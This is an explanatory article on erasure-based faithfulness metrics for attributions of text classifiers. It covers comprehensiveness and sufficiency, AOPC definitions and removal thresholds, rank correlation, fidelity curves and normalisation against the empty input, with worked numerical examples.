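# Averaging, normalising and comparing erasure-based faithfulness metrics

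## What an erasure test measures

Erasure-based faithfulness metrics test an explanation of a machine-learning model's output by changing the input. The evaluator deletes the words that the explanation marks as important, or everything except those words, then runs the model again and records how much its output changes. Researchers mainly use these metrics to compare explanation methods on the same model and texts.

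The model under test is usually a text classifier, which gives each of a fixed set of classes a probability for a piece of text. A sentiment classifier might give a film review 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative", and so predict "positive". The classifier reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

An attribution gives each token a score for how much it mattered to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts attribution methods into families. Perturbation methods delete or replace a token and use the change in output as its score. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the token. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. Some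 researchers take the scores directly from attention weights, the numbers many networks use internally to weight their tokens. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that every additive one compares the input with a reference point, explicit or not.

A rationale is a subset of the input presented as the evidence for an output. Some models select one directly. Otherwise, the evaluator builds one from the tokens with the highest attribution scores. Most erasure tests begin with this step because the evaluator needs to turn the scores into a set of tokens to delete.

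### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

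They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. So user performance doesn't test faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test it either, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

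An explanation method can agree more closely with human judgement than another and still do worse on an erasure test. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On reports of clinical trials, attention weights matched the human markings far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016 on a precision-recall measure with a maximum of 1). But deleting the tokens that gradients ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.046 on average, while deleting those that attention ranked highest raised it by 0.002. Both effects are small, and the model performed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.429.

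Erasure tests don't rely on human opinion, but they do assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. It fails when text is redundant. For example, if two sentences in a question each show that it is about sport, deleting either one changes little, even if the model relied on both. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) zeroed the attention on the most heavily weighted sentence of a text, and in each of four datasets the classifier kept its decision more than 84% of the time. They suspect that redundancy affected these results.

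### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two metrics that most later work uses. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives, on the full input x, to the class it predicts there, and let r be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency, in this difference form, is the fall when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. The name makes it easy to assume the opposite.

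Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned sufficiency round so that higher is better for both metrics, and put a floor of zero under both differences:

floored comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r))

reversed sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone))

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The table gives scores for three one-word rationales, using invented probabilities for "positive" in the second and third columns.

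| Rationale | Without it | It alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, difference form | Floored comprehensiveness | Reversed sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| thin | 0.97 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

An erasure test tracks the probability of the class the model predicted on the full input, even if erasing words changes the prediction. Without "superb", the classifier predicts "negative" with probability 0.65. Comparing the probabilities of the two predicted classes would give 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 and miss more than half of the effect. The test also doesn't use the correct label, because an explanation can correctly identify the words that led to a wrong prediction.

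Two of the differences in the table are negative because the classifier is more confident with "thin" removed, or with "superb" alone, than with the whole sentence. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative comprehensiveness counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction. "Thin" was not the reason, because it counted against "positive". A negative sufficiency is less of a problem, since it only means that the rest of the text lowered the classifier's confidence. Mean sufficiency can also be negative on real datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, it was −0.154 in difference form for LIME's rationales.

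The floor discards this information. "Superb" gets a perfect 1.00, as would any other rationale that scored 0.90 or more on its own. The floor also changes averages. Two texts with comprehensiveness 0.10 and −0.10 average 0 in the original form and 0.05 with the floor, so converting a published mean from one form to the other requires the individual scores. Carton and colleagues found similar qualitative trends with and without the floor in their own data.

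Recent papers add further variants, so readers need to see the formula behind a score to interpret it. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop in probability by the full-input probability, which makes the comprehensiveness of "superb" 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps the usual idea but mainly calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity".

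### Other erasure metrics

Several other metrics use the same raw material, which is the model's output on altered inputs.

- Deletion and insertion curves: Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove an image's pixels from most to least important and take the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability (lower is better), or add the pixels in that order to a blurred copy (higher is better).
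- Decision-flip metrics: Serrano and Smith erase from the top of the ranking until the predicted class changes, and the fewer erasures the better. An attribution with "superb" at the top needs one word of nine, or 0.11. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) also tests whether erasing the single top token is enough.
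- Correlation between attribution and output drop: *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes a software toolkit, replaces each feature in turn with an uninformative value and checks whether higher-scored features cause larger drops (higher is better).
- Monotonicity: the same toolkit starts from an uninformative input and restores the features from least to most important, and the probability ought to rise at every step.
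- Infidelity: Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the attribution to predict how much each of many perturbations will change the output, and average the squared error (lower is better). If an attribution gives "superb" 0.50 and erasing the word costs 0.55, that perturbation adds an error of 0.0025.

Infidelity depends on the size of the attribution scores. Doubling every score changes infidelity but leaves comprehensiveness, sufficiency, curves and decision flips unchanged, because those metrics use only how the scores rank the tokens.

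### Comparing two rankings

With this many metrics, an evaluator needs to know whether they put explanation methods in the same order. A rank correlation answers with one number, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) supplies a real case to practise on. Four methods explained a classifier's output on one sentence from a film review, and two metrics ranked the explanations, with 1 as the best:

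| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by share of tokens erased before a decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

Kendall's tau compares the methods in pairs. Four methods make six pairs, and the metrics agree on only one, with both ranking integrated gradients above the saliency map. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank, which here are 3, −3, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 18, so for n methods rho is 1 − 6 × 18 / (n(n² − 1)), which is −0.80 for n = 4. The two statistics usually have the same sign, but their values are not interchangeable.

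Before correlating, the evaluator has to rank the methods from best to worst under each metric, because lower is better for some metrics and forgetting to reverse the order flips the sign of the correlation. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between methods, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3. With only four methods, high correlations can easily arise by chance. There are 24 possible orderings, and four of them have a tau of at least 0.67 with any given ordering, so two unrelated metrics would agree that well one time in six.

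Rank correlation can be computed over tokens as well as over methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods that differ this much cannot all be equally faithful to one model under one fixed test, which is why a test is needed.

### The evaluator's decisions

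The formulas leave open, among other things, the replacement rule, which is the choice of what goes where a token was (nothing, a mask token, a vector of zeros or a rewritten phrase). Deleting "superb" from the example leaves "The plot is thin but the acting is", so the drop of 0.55 mixes the effect of losing the word with the effect of leaving the sentence unfinished. Petsiuk and colleagues met the same problem with images. A classifier may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they inserted pixels into a blurred image instead. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which an erasure is valid only if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. Most classifiers don't meet this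 condition when key words are deleted, because they weren't trained on such text.

Another choice is the removal threshold, which is how much to erase. DeYoung and colleagues set it for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales, and also averaged scores over a series of thresholds from 1% to 50% of the tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of large language models, uses 10% to 50%. In the example sentence, 10% is less than one word, while in an average clinical-trial report in ERASER it is 476 tokens.

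A score is also hard to interpret without reference points. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, which is less impressive given that randomly ordered tokens got 0.081. Carton and colleagues use the null difference as a reference point, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the model gets an empty input. Other researchers use the best and worst possible orders of removal.

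Last comes the choice of metric, and more careful measurement will not always settle it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four on/off features and three attributions of one output. After rescaling so that the full input scores 1, the top-two rationales of the three attributions come out as follows:

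| Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency, difference form | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 (best) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 (best) | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 (best) |

Each metric has a different winner, although the model is well behaved (switching a feature on never lowers its score) and nobody has made an error. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to the explanations themselves. Nothing in a rationale indicates whether the output depends on the selected features or whether those features are enough to produce it, and these are different facts about a model. On their account, the evaluator has to decide which of the two the explanation is meant to convey and justify that choice by how people will use the explanation.

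## Averaging scores over removal thresholds

An attribution doesn't mark where the important tokens stop, so any single removal threshold is partly arbitrary, and the score depends on it. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales, but a model can rely on fewer or more words than people mark. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) add that this length is unavailable where nobody has annotated the data, and that scores can't be compared between datasets when the threshold changes with the dataset.

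Researchers usually avoid this problem by erasing at several thresholds and averaging the drops. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

### Building the average

For one input, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the tokens from highest to lowest attribution score.
2. Erase the top k tokens and run the model on what is left.
3. Record how far the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen.
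4. Repeat for other values of k.
5. Average the recorded drops.

In the earlier example, the classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive with probability 0.90. Suppose an attribution ranks "superb" first, "acting" second and "thin" last. The probabilities are invented.

| k | Words left | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plot is thin but the acting is | 0.35 | 0.55 |
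| 2 | The plot is thin but the is | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The plot is thin the is | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | The plot is thin the | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 5 | The plot is thin | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 6 | plot is thin | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 7 | plot thin | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 8 | thin | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 9 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The drops add up to 6.21, and dividing by nine gives an AOPC of 0.69. On a plot of probability against k, each drop is the distance from the starting height down to the curve, which is why the measure is called the area over the perturbation curve. The deletion metric of Petsiuk and colleagues is the area under the same curve. Here that area is the mean of the nine probabilities, 0.21, which equals the starting probability of 0.90 minus the AOPC. The two measures therefore rank explanation methods identically on a single input with the same steps.

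The average rewards a good order because a token erased early stays erased. "Superb" is missing in all nine steps, "acting" in eight and "thin" in only one. If d(r) is the extra drop when the token at rank r goes, then for N tokens:

AOPC = [N × d(1) + (N − 1) × d(2) + … + 1 × d(N)] / N

Moving a token with a large effect up the list therefore raises the score, as long as the size of its effect doesn't depend on which other tokens have been removed.

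### Three definitions of AOPC

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced AOPC for image classifiers. They ranked regions of 9 × 9 pixels by a heatmap, which is an attribution over an image, and replaced the pixels in the top regions with random values. If L is the last step, their definition is:

AOPC = (sum of the drops for k = 0, 1, …, L) / (L + 1)

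They then averaged over all images. They stopped at 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they wanted to know whether a heatmap identifies the relevant regions, not how it ranks the irrelevant ones. Since the replacement pixels were random, they repeated the process ten times. Each dataset had 5,040 images, so testing one heatmap method on one dataset required about five million altered images.

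DeYoung and colleagues adapted the measure to text in their ERASER benchmark. They erase the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens rather than a fixed number, because document length varies so much between datasets. Their formula keeps the zero step of the original, so it divides the sum of the five drops by six.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) erase the tokens one at a time until none are left, then add up the scores from each step and divide by the number of tokens, N. They cite Samek and colleagues for the measure but start counting at step 1. Their sufficiency score is the same average, but with the least important tokens erased first, so a low score is good. They also rescale both scores against the best and worst removal orders for each input.

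All three definitions apply to the example sentence, if words stand in for image regions and L is 3 in the first row:

| Definition | Steps | Divisor | AOPC of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 0 to L | L + 1 | 0.475 |
| DeYoung and colleagues (ERASER) | 0, then 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | 6 | 0.508 |
| Edin and colleagues | 1 to N | N | 0.690 |

The model, the sentence and the ranking are the same in every row.

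Part of the difference comes from the zero step. Erasing nothing causes no drop, so this step adds one to the divisor without changing the sum. It multiplies the average by L/(L + 1), which is 0.99 for 100 steps and 0.83 for five. With five steps, comprehensiveness under ERASER's formula therefore can't exceed 0.83, even if every erasure takes the probability from 1 to 0. LIME's published score of 0.437 on e-SNLI would be 0.524 as a plain mean of five drops. Zaman and Belinkov describe the same metric as an average of the scores for each bin, which suggests dividing by five. Scores from different papers may therefore use different divisors, which readers can check in the code.

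With a fixed set of thresholds, the zero step doesn't change which method scores best. If the number of steps depends on text length, however, the zero step shrinks the scores of short texts more than those of long ones (by 10% for nine words and 0.2% for 500), which can shift a dataset average. The effect on sufficiency is different because keeping the top 0% of tokens gives the model an empty input. DeYoung and colleagues define average sufficiency "analogously", and read literally, this definition makes the zero step contribute the full difference between the model's outputs on the complete and empty inputs. That adds the same amount to every method's score on a given text, but the score no longer reflects the five thresholds alone.

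### Short texts and long texts

Percentages also have to be rounded to whole numbers of tokens. In a text of 20 tokens, 1% is a fifth of a token. Rounding down adds a second step at which nothing is erased. Rounding up erases one token, as the 5% threshold already does, so the top token's effect counts twice. ERASER's printed formula doesn't specify how to round, and the choice can change the score a lot. In the nine-word example, rounding up erases 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 words and gives the 0.508 in the table, while rounding down erases 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 words and gives 0.217. Rounding matters for real data too, since the average e-SNLI input has 16 tokens, and even 5% of that is less than one token.

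In long texts the problem is dilution. Suppose that erasing one decisive token costs 0.60 and that no other token matters. One method ranks this token first and another ranks it fifth. The table gives plain means, without a zero step and with percentages rounded up:

| Text length | Thresholds | Decisive token first | Decisive token fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | every token | 0.60 | 0.48 |
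| 20 tokens | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 500 tokens | every token | 0.60 | 0.595 |
| 500 tokens | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same mistake lowers the score by 0.48 in the short text but doesn't change it in the long one, where 1% already covers five tokens. In the all-steps version, only four steps separate the methods, and averaging them with nearly 500 steps that have no further effect makes the difference very small. Steps before the drop can also dilute a score. If a long article repeats its evidence ten times, every erasure that leaves at least one copy may contribute zero. An evaluator who cares about the first few tokens removed from a long text needs thresholds in that range, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

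Averaged scores can differ very little between attribution methods. Zaman and Belinkov applied ERASER's thresholds to the English part of XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They tested eight attribution methods in 13 versions. Comprehensiveness ranged only from 0.278 to 0.316 and sufficiency, in difference form, from 0.231 to 0.321. The standard deviations across methods were 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 on their own metric, which correlates the attributions for a sentence with those for its translations.

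They conclude that erasure metrics can't properly separate the methods, because the unnatural inputs that erasure creates add too much noise. The comparison of standard deviations is weaker evidence than it looks, since one metric is a correlation and the other two are differences in probability. A spread of 0.01 could still be reliable if it were the same for every retrained model. The thresholds may also have contributed to the poor separation. In a sentence pair of 30 tokens, the first two thresholds erase at most two tokens, while the last erases half the input for every method.

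### When the curves cross

Two methods can have similar averages but very different curves. The following example uses invented drops at ERASER's five thresholds. The running mean in each row is the average of all drops up to that row, without a zero step.

| Threshold | Drop, method A | Drop, method B | Running mean, A | Running mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
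| 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.163 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.260 | 0.280 |

Averaged over all five thresholds, B scores higher than A, 0.28 to 0.26. (Dividing the sum by six instead of five gives 0.233 and 0.217, which keeps the order.) Without the 50% threshold, A scores higher, 0.225 to 0.163. A is better at finding the few tokens with the largest effect, while B finds a larger group whose joint removal greatly changes the prediction. If users will see three highlighted words in a 30-word text, the 10% threshold is the relevant one, and A's score there is twice B's.

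If one curve lies above the other at every threshold, its method ranks higher under any weighting of those thresholds, so the average is a safe summary. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. Here B ranks higher if the 50% threshold gets more than about 15% of the total weight and the other four share the rest equally. The plain mean gives that threshold 20%, so B ranks higher under it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat the thresholds and their weights as part of the metric's definition, to be fixed in advance for all explanations.

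ERASER's equal weights also mean that its AOPC isn't a true area. Three of the five thresholds lie at 10% or below, so the start of the curve gets much more weight than its share of the plot's width. If the points are joined with straight lines, the area from 0 to 50% divided by the width is 0.43 for B and 0.33 for A. B's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.11 because most of the plot lies between 20% and 50%. Neither weighting is wrong, but extra weight at the start suits short explanations better.

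Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC as a function of L, which shows how the stopping point affects the score. On a dataset of photographed places, heatmaps based on gradients clearly beat a random order of regions "at least initially", a qualification that a single final score would have left out. It is better to plot the drops themselves, though, because AOPC is a running mean and reacts late to changes in them. If the drops in the table are joined by straight lines, A's and B's lines cross at about 16% of the tokens, but B's running mean only overtakes A's at the last threshold.

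A curve averaged over many texts can also mislead. If half the texts lose 0.80 at the first threshold and the other half lose 0.80 only at the last, the mean curve starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.80, although no single text has that curve. Plotting the spread across texts, or a few individual curves, shows the two groups. A curve that turns back towards its starting height is also informative. In the nine-word example, the drop shrinks from 0.78 to 0.40 at the end because "thin" was the classifier's last evidence for "negative", and without it the output favours no class.

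### Explanations of different sizes

Rank-based thresholds assume that all ranked items are the same size. Sun compares explanations whose items differ in size. Each input has two parts, such as a claim and its evidence, and the explanations rank single tokens, pairs of tokens (one from each part) or pairs of longer spans. Erasing the top three items removes three tokens if the items are single tokens, up to six if they are token pairs and often more if they are span pairs. Span pairs could therefore score higher on comprehensiveness simply because erasing them removes more text.

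Sun uses a dynamic threshold, which varies between texts but is the same for all explanations of one text. It equals the number of different tokens in the top k span pairs, with k set to 3. The evaluator then takes enough items from each of the other explanations to reach the same number of tokens. If the top three span pairs contain 11 different tokens, the evaluator erases the 11 highest-scored single tokens, and takes token pairs from the top of their list until they also cover 11 tokens.

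The match is exact only at the largest erasure. Sun describes masking one more item at a time up to that limit and averaging the results. Single tokens then go through 11 small steps and span pairs through three large ones, so the averages still cover different amounts of text. This puts single tokens at a disadvantage in the comprehensiveness test, because their early steps erase little. They still scored best in seven of 12 comparisons (two datasets, two models and three attribution techniques), and token pairs scored best in the other five. In the sufficiency test, span pairs scored best in seven of 12, but this result is harder to trust because the uneven steps favour span pairs, which keep more text at each step.

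Sun also averages label changes instead of probabilities. In the comprehensiveness test, each erasure scores 1 if the model's predicted class changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of erasures that changed the prediction. This is easy to interpret, but it ignores any drop in probability too small to change the predicted class, and the score depends on how confident the model was before erasure.

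Methods A and B from the crossing example show how much this matters. Suppose there are two classes, so the label changes when the predicted class's probability falls below 0.50. If that probability is 0.92 on the full input, A's largest drop takes it to 0.52, so A never changes the label and scores 0. B changes the label at two of the five thresholds and scores 0.40. If the probability on the full input is 0.78 and the drops stay the same, A changes the label at three thresholds and scores 0.60, while B still scores 0.40, so the ranking reverses.

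The direction of Sun's sufficiency score is inconsistent. The text describes a count of changed predictions, and the charts mark lower as better, but the printed formula gives 1 when the predicted label is unchanged, which would make higher better.

### Fidelity curves

All the curves so far depend on a ranking, which a rationale highlighted by a person lacks because each word is either in it or out. Carton and colleagues developed fidelity curves for this case. They randomly remove 0% to 100% of the tokens from the rationale, in steps of 5%, and recompute sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each step. They average over several random draws and plot both scores, normalised by the null difference so that higher is better for both.

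A token taken out of the rationale has different effects on the two scores. For sufficiency, the model no longer sees it. For comprehensiveness, the model sees it again, because the token now belongs to the rest of the text, which stays in place when the evaluator erases the rationale. If several tokens each support the prediction on their own, one of them is enough to restore it, and comprehensiveness falls quickly. If the tokens only work together, a single returned token achieves little, and comprehensiveness falls slowly. Carton and colleagues use this to read four properties from the two curves:

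| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity (few unnecessary tokens) | falls fast | falls fast |
| Redundancy | falls slowly | falls fast |
| Irrelevance (many tokens that don't matter) | falls slowly | falls slowly |
| Dependence | falls fast | falls slowly |

Small examples support two of these rows. In each, a two-word rationale starts with both scores at 1 and then loses one word at random. If either word is enough alone, sufficiency stays at 1 and comprehensiveness falls to 0, which matches redundancy. If both words are necessary, sufficiency falls to 0 and comprehensiveness stays at 1, which matches dependence.

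The other two rows are harder to tell apart. If a rationale has two words that each contribute half the effect, removing one leaves both scores at 0.5. If it has one decisive word and nine that don't matter, removing five at random takes out the decisive word half the time, so both scores again average 0.5. The two curves fall at the same rate, even though the second rationale is mostly padding, because the horizontal axis is the share of the rationale removed, not the number of tokens. Fidelity curves are therefore better evidence of redundancy and dependence than of irrelevance.

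Carton and colleagues drew the curves for human rationales in six datasets, with the language model RoBERTa as the classifier:

| Dataset | Task | Mean rationale length in words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | sentiment of film reviews | 82.4 | slow | fast |
| SST | sentiment of review snippets | 6.5 | slow | fast |
| WikiAttack | personal attacks in comments | 6.5 | slow | fast |
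| MultiRC | questions about a passage | 69.8 | fast | slow |
| e-SNLI | relation between two sentences | 5.0 | fast | slow |
| FEVER | checking claims against Wikipedia | 53.6 | fast | fast |

The rationales in the first three datasets are redundant, most strongly in Movie. This fits the tasks, since a hostile review usually contains many negative phrases, any of which may be enough for the classifier. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the tokens depend on each other. A MultiRC rationale consists of two to four sentences that a reader needs together to answer the question.

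FEVER's texts and rationales are similar in length to MultiRC's, but its comprehensiveness falls fast. Carton and colleagues suggest that this is because each FEVER rationale is one continuous passage, with less need to combine separate pieces. In their text they call the FEVER pattern irrelevance, but in their key a fast fall in both comprehensiveness and sufficiency indicates brevity. Brevity is the more consistent reading, because they also infer from FEVER's fast fall in sufficiency that its rationales have fewer irrelevant or redundant tokens.

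The split between the two groups of tasks is suggestive, but Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotators' instructions. Rounding is also a problem. An average e-SNLI rationale has five words, so a 5% step is a quarter of a word, and a curve with 21 points represents only about six distinct erasures.

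## Normalising against the empty input and the full input

A classifier can favour one class even when its input is empty, and this inflates the sufficiency of rationales for that class. Carton and colleagues found an example in WikiAttack, where the classifier decides whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. One comment reads "makes sense . have a good one". It contains no attack, so the annotators highlighted nothing and the rationale is empty. The classifier also predicts "no attack" for an empty comment, with almost the same confidence, so the empty rationale gets a reversed sufficiency of 0.971. Its comprehensiveness is 0 because removing it leaves the comment unchanged.

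### The null difference

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring what the model does without any text. Write p(empty) for the probability that the model gives, on an empty input, to the class it predicted on the full input x. Then:

null difference = max(0, p(x) − p(empty))

The value depends on the balance of classes in the training data, on any bias the model has learned and on how confident its outputs are. With S for reversed sufficiency and C for floored comprehensiveness, the normalised scores for a rationale r are:

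normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(empty)) / (1 − S(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = C(r) / C(whole input)

Both denominators equal the null difference. The last step is to clip the scores, which turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Where no floor or clipping applies, the formulas reduce to:

normalised sufficiency = (p(r alone) − p(empty)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

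Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on the full input, 0.60 on the empty input, 0.90 on the rationale alone and 0.70 without the rationale. The null difference is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Normalised sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86, so the rationale alone produces 86% of the increase in confidence from the empty input to the full input. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71, so removing the rationale eliminates 71% of that increase. The raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, 0.95 and 0.25, are hard to compare with each other. For the WikiAttack comment, the null difference is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029, and normalised sufficiency is 0.

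Normalising also helps when comparing tasks with different numbers of classes. On an empty input, a model with no preference gives each class a probability of 0.50 if there are two classes and 0.25 if there are four. If its full-input probability is 0.95 in both cases, a drop of 0.40 is 89% of the null difference in the two-class task and 57% in the four-class task.

The upper limit of 1 rests on the assumption that erasing part of a text won't cause a much larger drop than erasing all of it. This fails when a text contains evidence for both classes. In the film-review sentence from the earlier sections, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, but erasing "superb" causes a drop of 0.55 because "thin" is still there. The ratio is 1.38, which clipping reduces to 1. All nine steps of that example cause drops of at least 0.40, so normalised comprehensiveness is 1 at every step and doesn't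 distinguish a drop of 0.40 from one of 0.80.

Because of the clipping, the score also depends on whether the evaluator normalises before or after averaging over removal thresholds. If two thresholds give drops of 0.20 and 0.60 and the null difference is 0.40, normalising and clipping each drop first gives 0.50 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Averaging the drops first gives 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.

### When the null difference is small

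If the empty input in the worked example gets 0.93 instead of 0.60, the null difference is only 0.02. A rationale that gets 0.93 on its own then scores 0 for normalised sufficiency and one that gets 0.94 scores 0.50, so a change of 0.01 in probability moves the score by half its range. The rationale from the example, with 0.90 alone and 0.70 without it, now has ratios of −1.5 for sufficiency and 12.5 for comprehensiveness. These are clipped to 0 and 1, although the probabilities with the rationale alone and without it are the same as before.

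Normalising divides an error in a measured probability by the null difference. For the WikiAttack comment, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.34.

If the model is at least as confident on the empty input as on the full one, the null difference is zero and the formulas divide by zero. This can happen when a text contains some evidence against the predicted class but the model favours that class strongly enough by default to predict it anyway. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator prevents the error, but the clipped score is then 0 if the drop is exactly zero and 1 if it is even slightly larger than the constant.

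Evaluators can deal with these inputs in two main ways:

- Exclude inputs whose null difference is below a chosen minimum. This doesn't favour any explanation method, because the null difference doesn't depend on the explanation. It does remove mostly predictions of the model's default class, so the average no longer describes the whole dataset. Two models will also lose different inputs, so a comparison between them should use only the inputs that both keep.
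- Put a floor under the denominator, such as 0.10. A drop of 0.01 with a null difference of 0.02 then scores 0.10 instead of 0.50. For sufficiency, the evaluator should divide p(r alone) − p(empty) by the floored denominator, which gives an empty rationale 0. The alternative, 1 − (p(x) − p(r alone)) / 0.10, is equivalent without the floor but gives an empty rationale 0.80 here, which brings back the original fault.

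In both cases the evaluator should report how many inputs in each class were affected and check whether the ranking of methods changes with the chosen minimum.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* instead divides by the full-input probability. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.50 on the full input, so this denominator can't come close to zero. But dividing by it doesn't correct for the model's default. In the worked example, the normalised score is 0.25 / 0.95 = 0.26 whether the empty input gets 0.60 or 0.93.

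### What normalisation explained about human rationales

Carton and colleagues developed the scores to measure how well human-marked rationales do on erasure tests. They compared RoBERTa with three less accurate classifiers on the same six datasets as for the fidelity curves. The three were logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; and an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order.

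In five of the six datasets, the raw scores rated human rationales as less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest, which was puzzling because RoBERTa was the better model. Normalisation corrected this trend. The trend can happen simply because of confidence, if the weaker models are less confident. If a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the full input and 0.50 on an empty one, even an empty rationale has a reversed sufficiency of 0.90. If the full-input probability is 0.99 instead, the empty rationale gets 0.51.

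Logistic regression on SST was an exception, with very high normalised scores for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues traced this to the model's class probabilities, which were often between 0.5 and 0.7 and made the null differences small. The scores may still be accurate, because SST rationales contain all the phrases with strong sentiment, and a model that only adds up word weights should return almost to its default output when they are removed. But small null differences magnify errors, so these scores are less certain than RoBERTa's.

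They then split RoBERTa's results by predicted class, which showed where the model's default had distorted the raw scores:

| Dataset | Difference between classes in the raw scores | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | rationales for "no attack" are more sufficient | they are much less sufficient |
| FEVER | rationales for "refutes" are more comprehensive than for "supports" | the classes are about even |
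| Movie | rationales for negative reviews are more comprehensive | the difference remains |
| MultiRC | rationales for "false" answers are more comprehensive | the difference remains |

In WikiAttack, annotators marked less than 5% of the words in harmless comments on average, compared with 35% in attacks. The normalised score for "no attack" is low partly because a completely empty rationale gets 0 by definition. The low score is still the more sensible result, because the same rationales also have low comprehensiveness.

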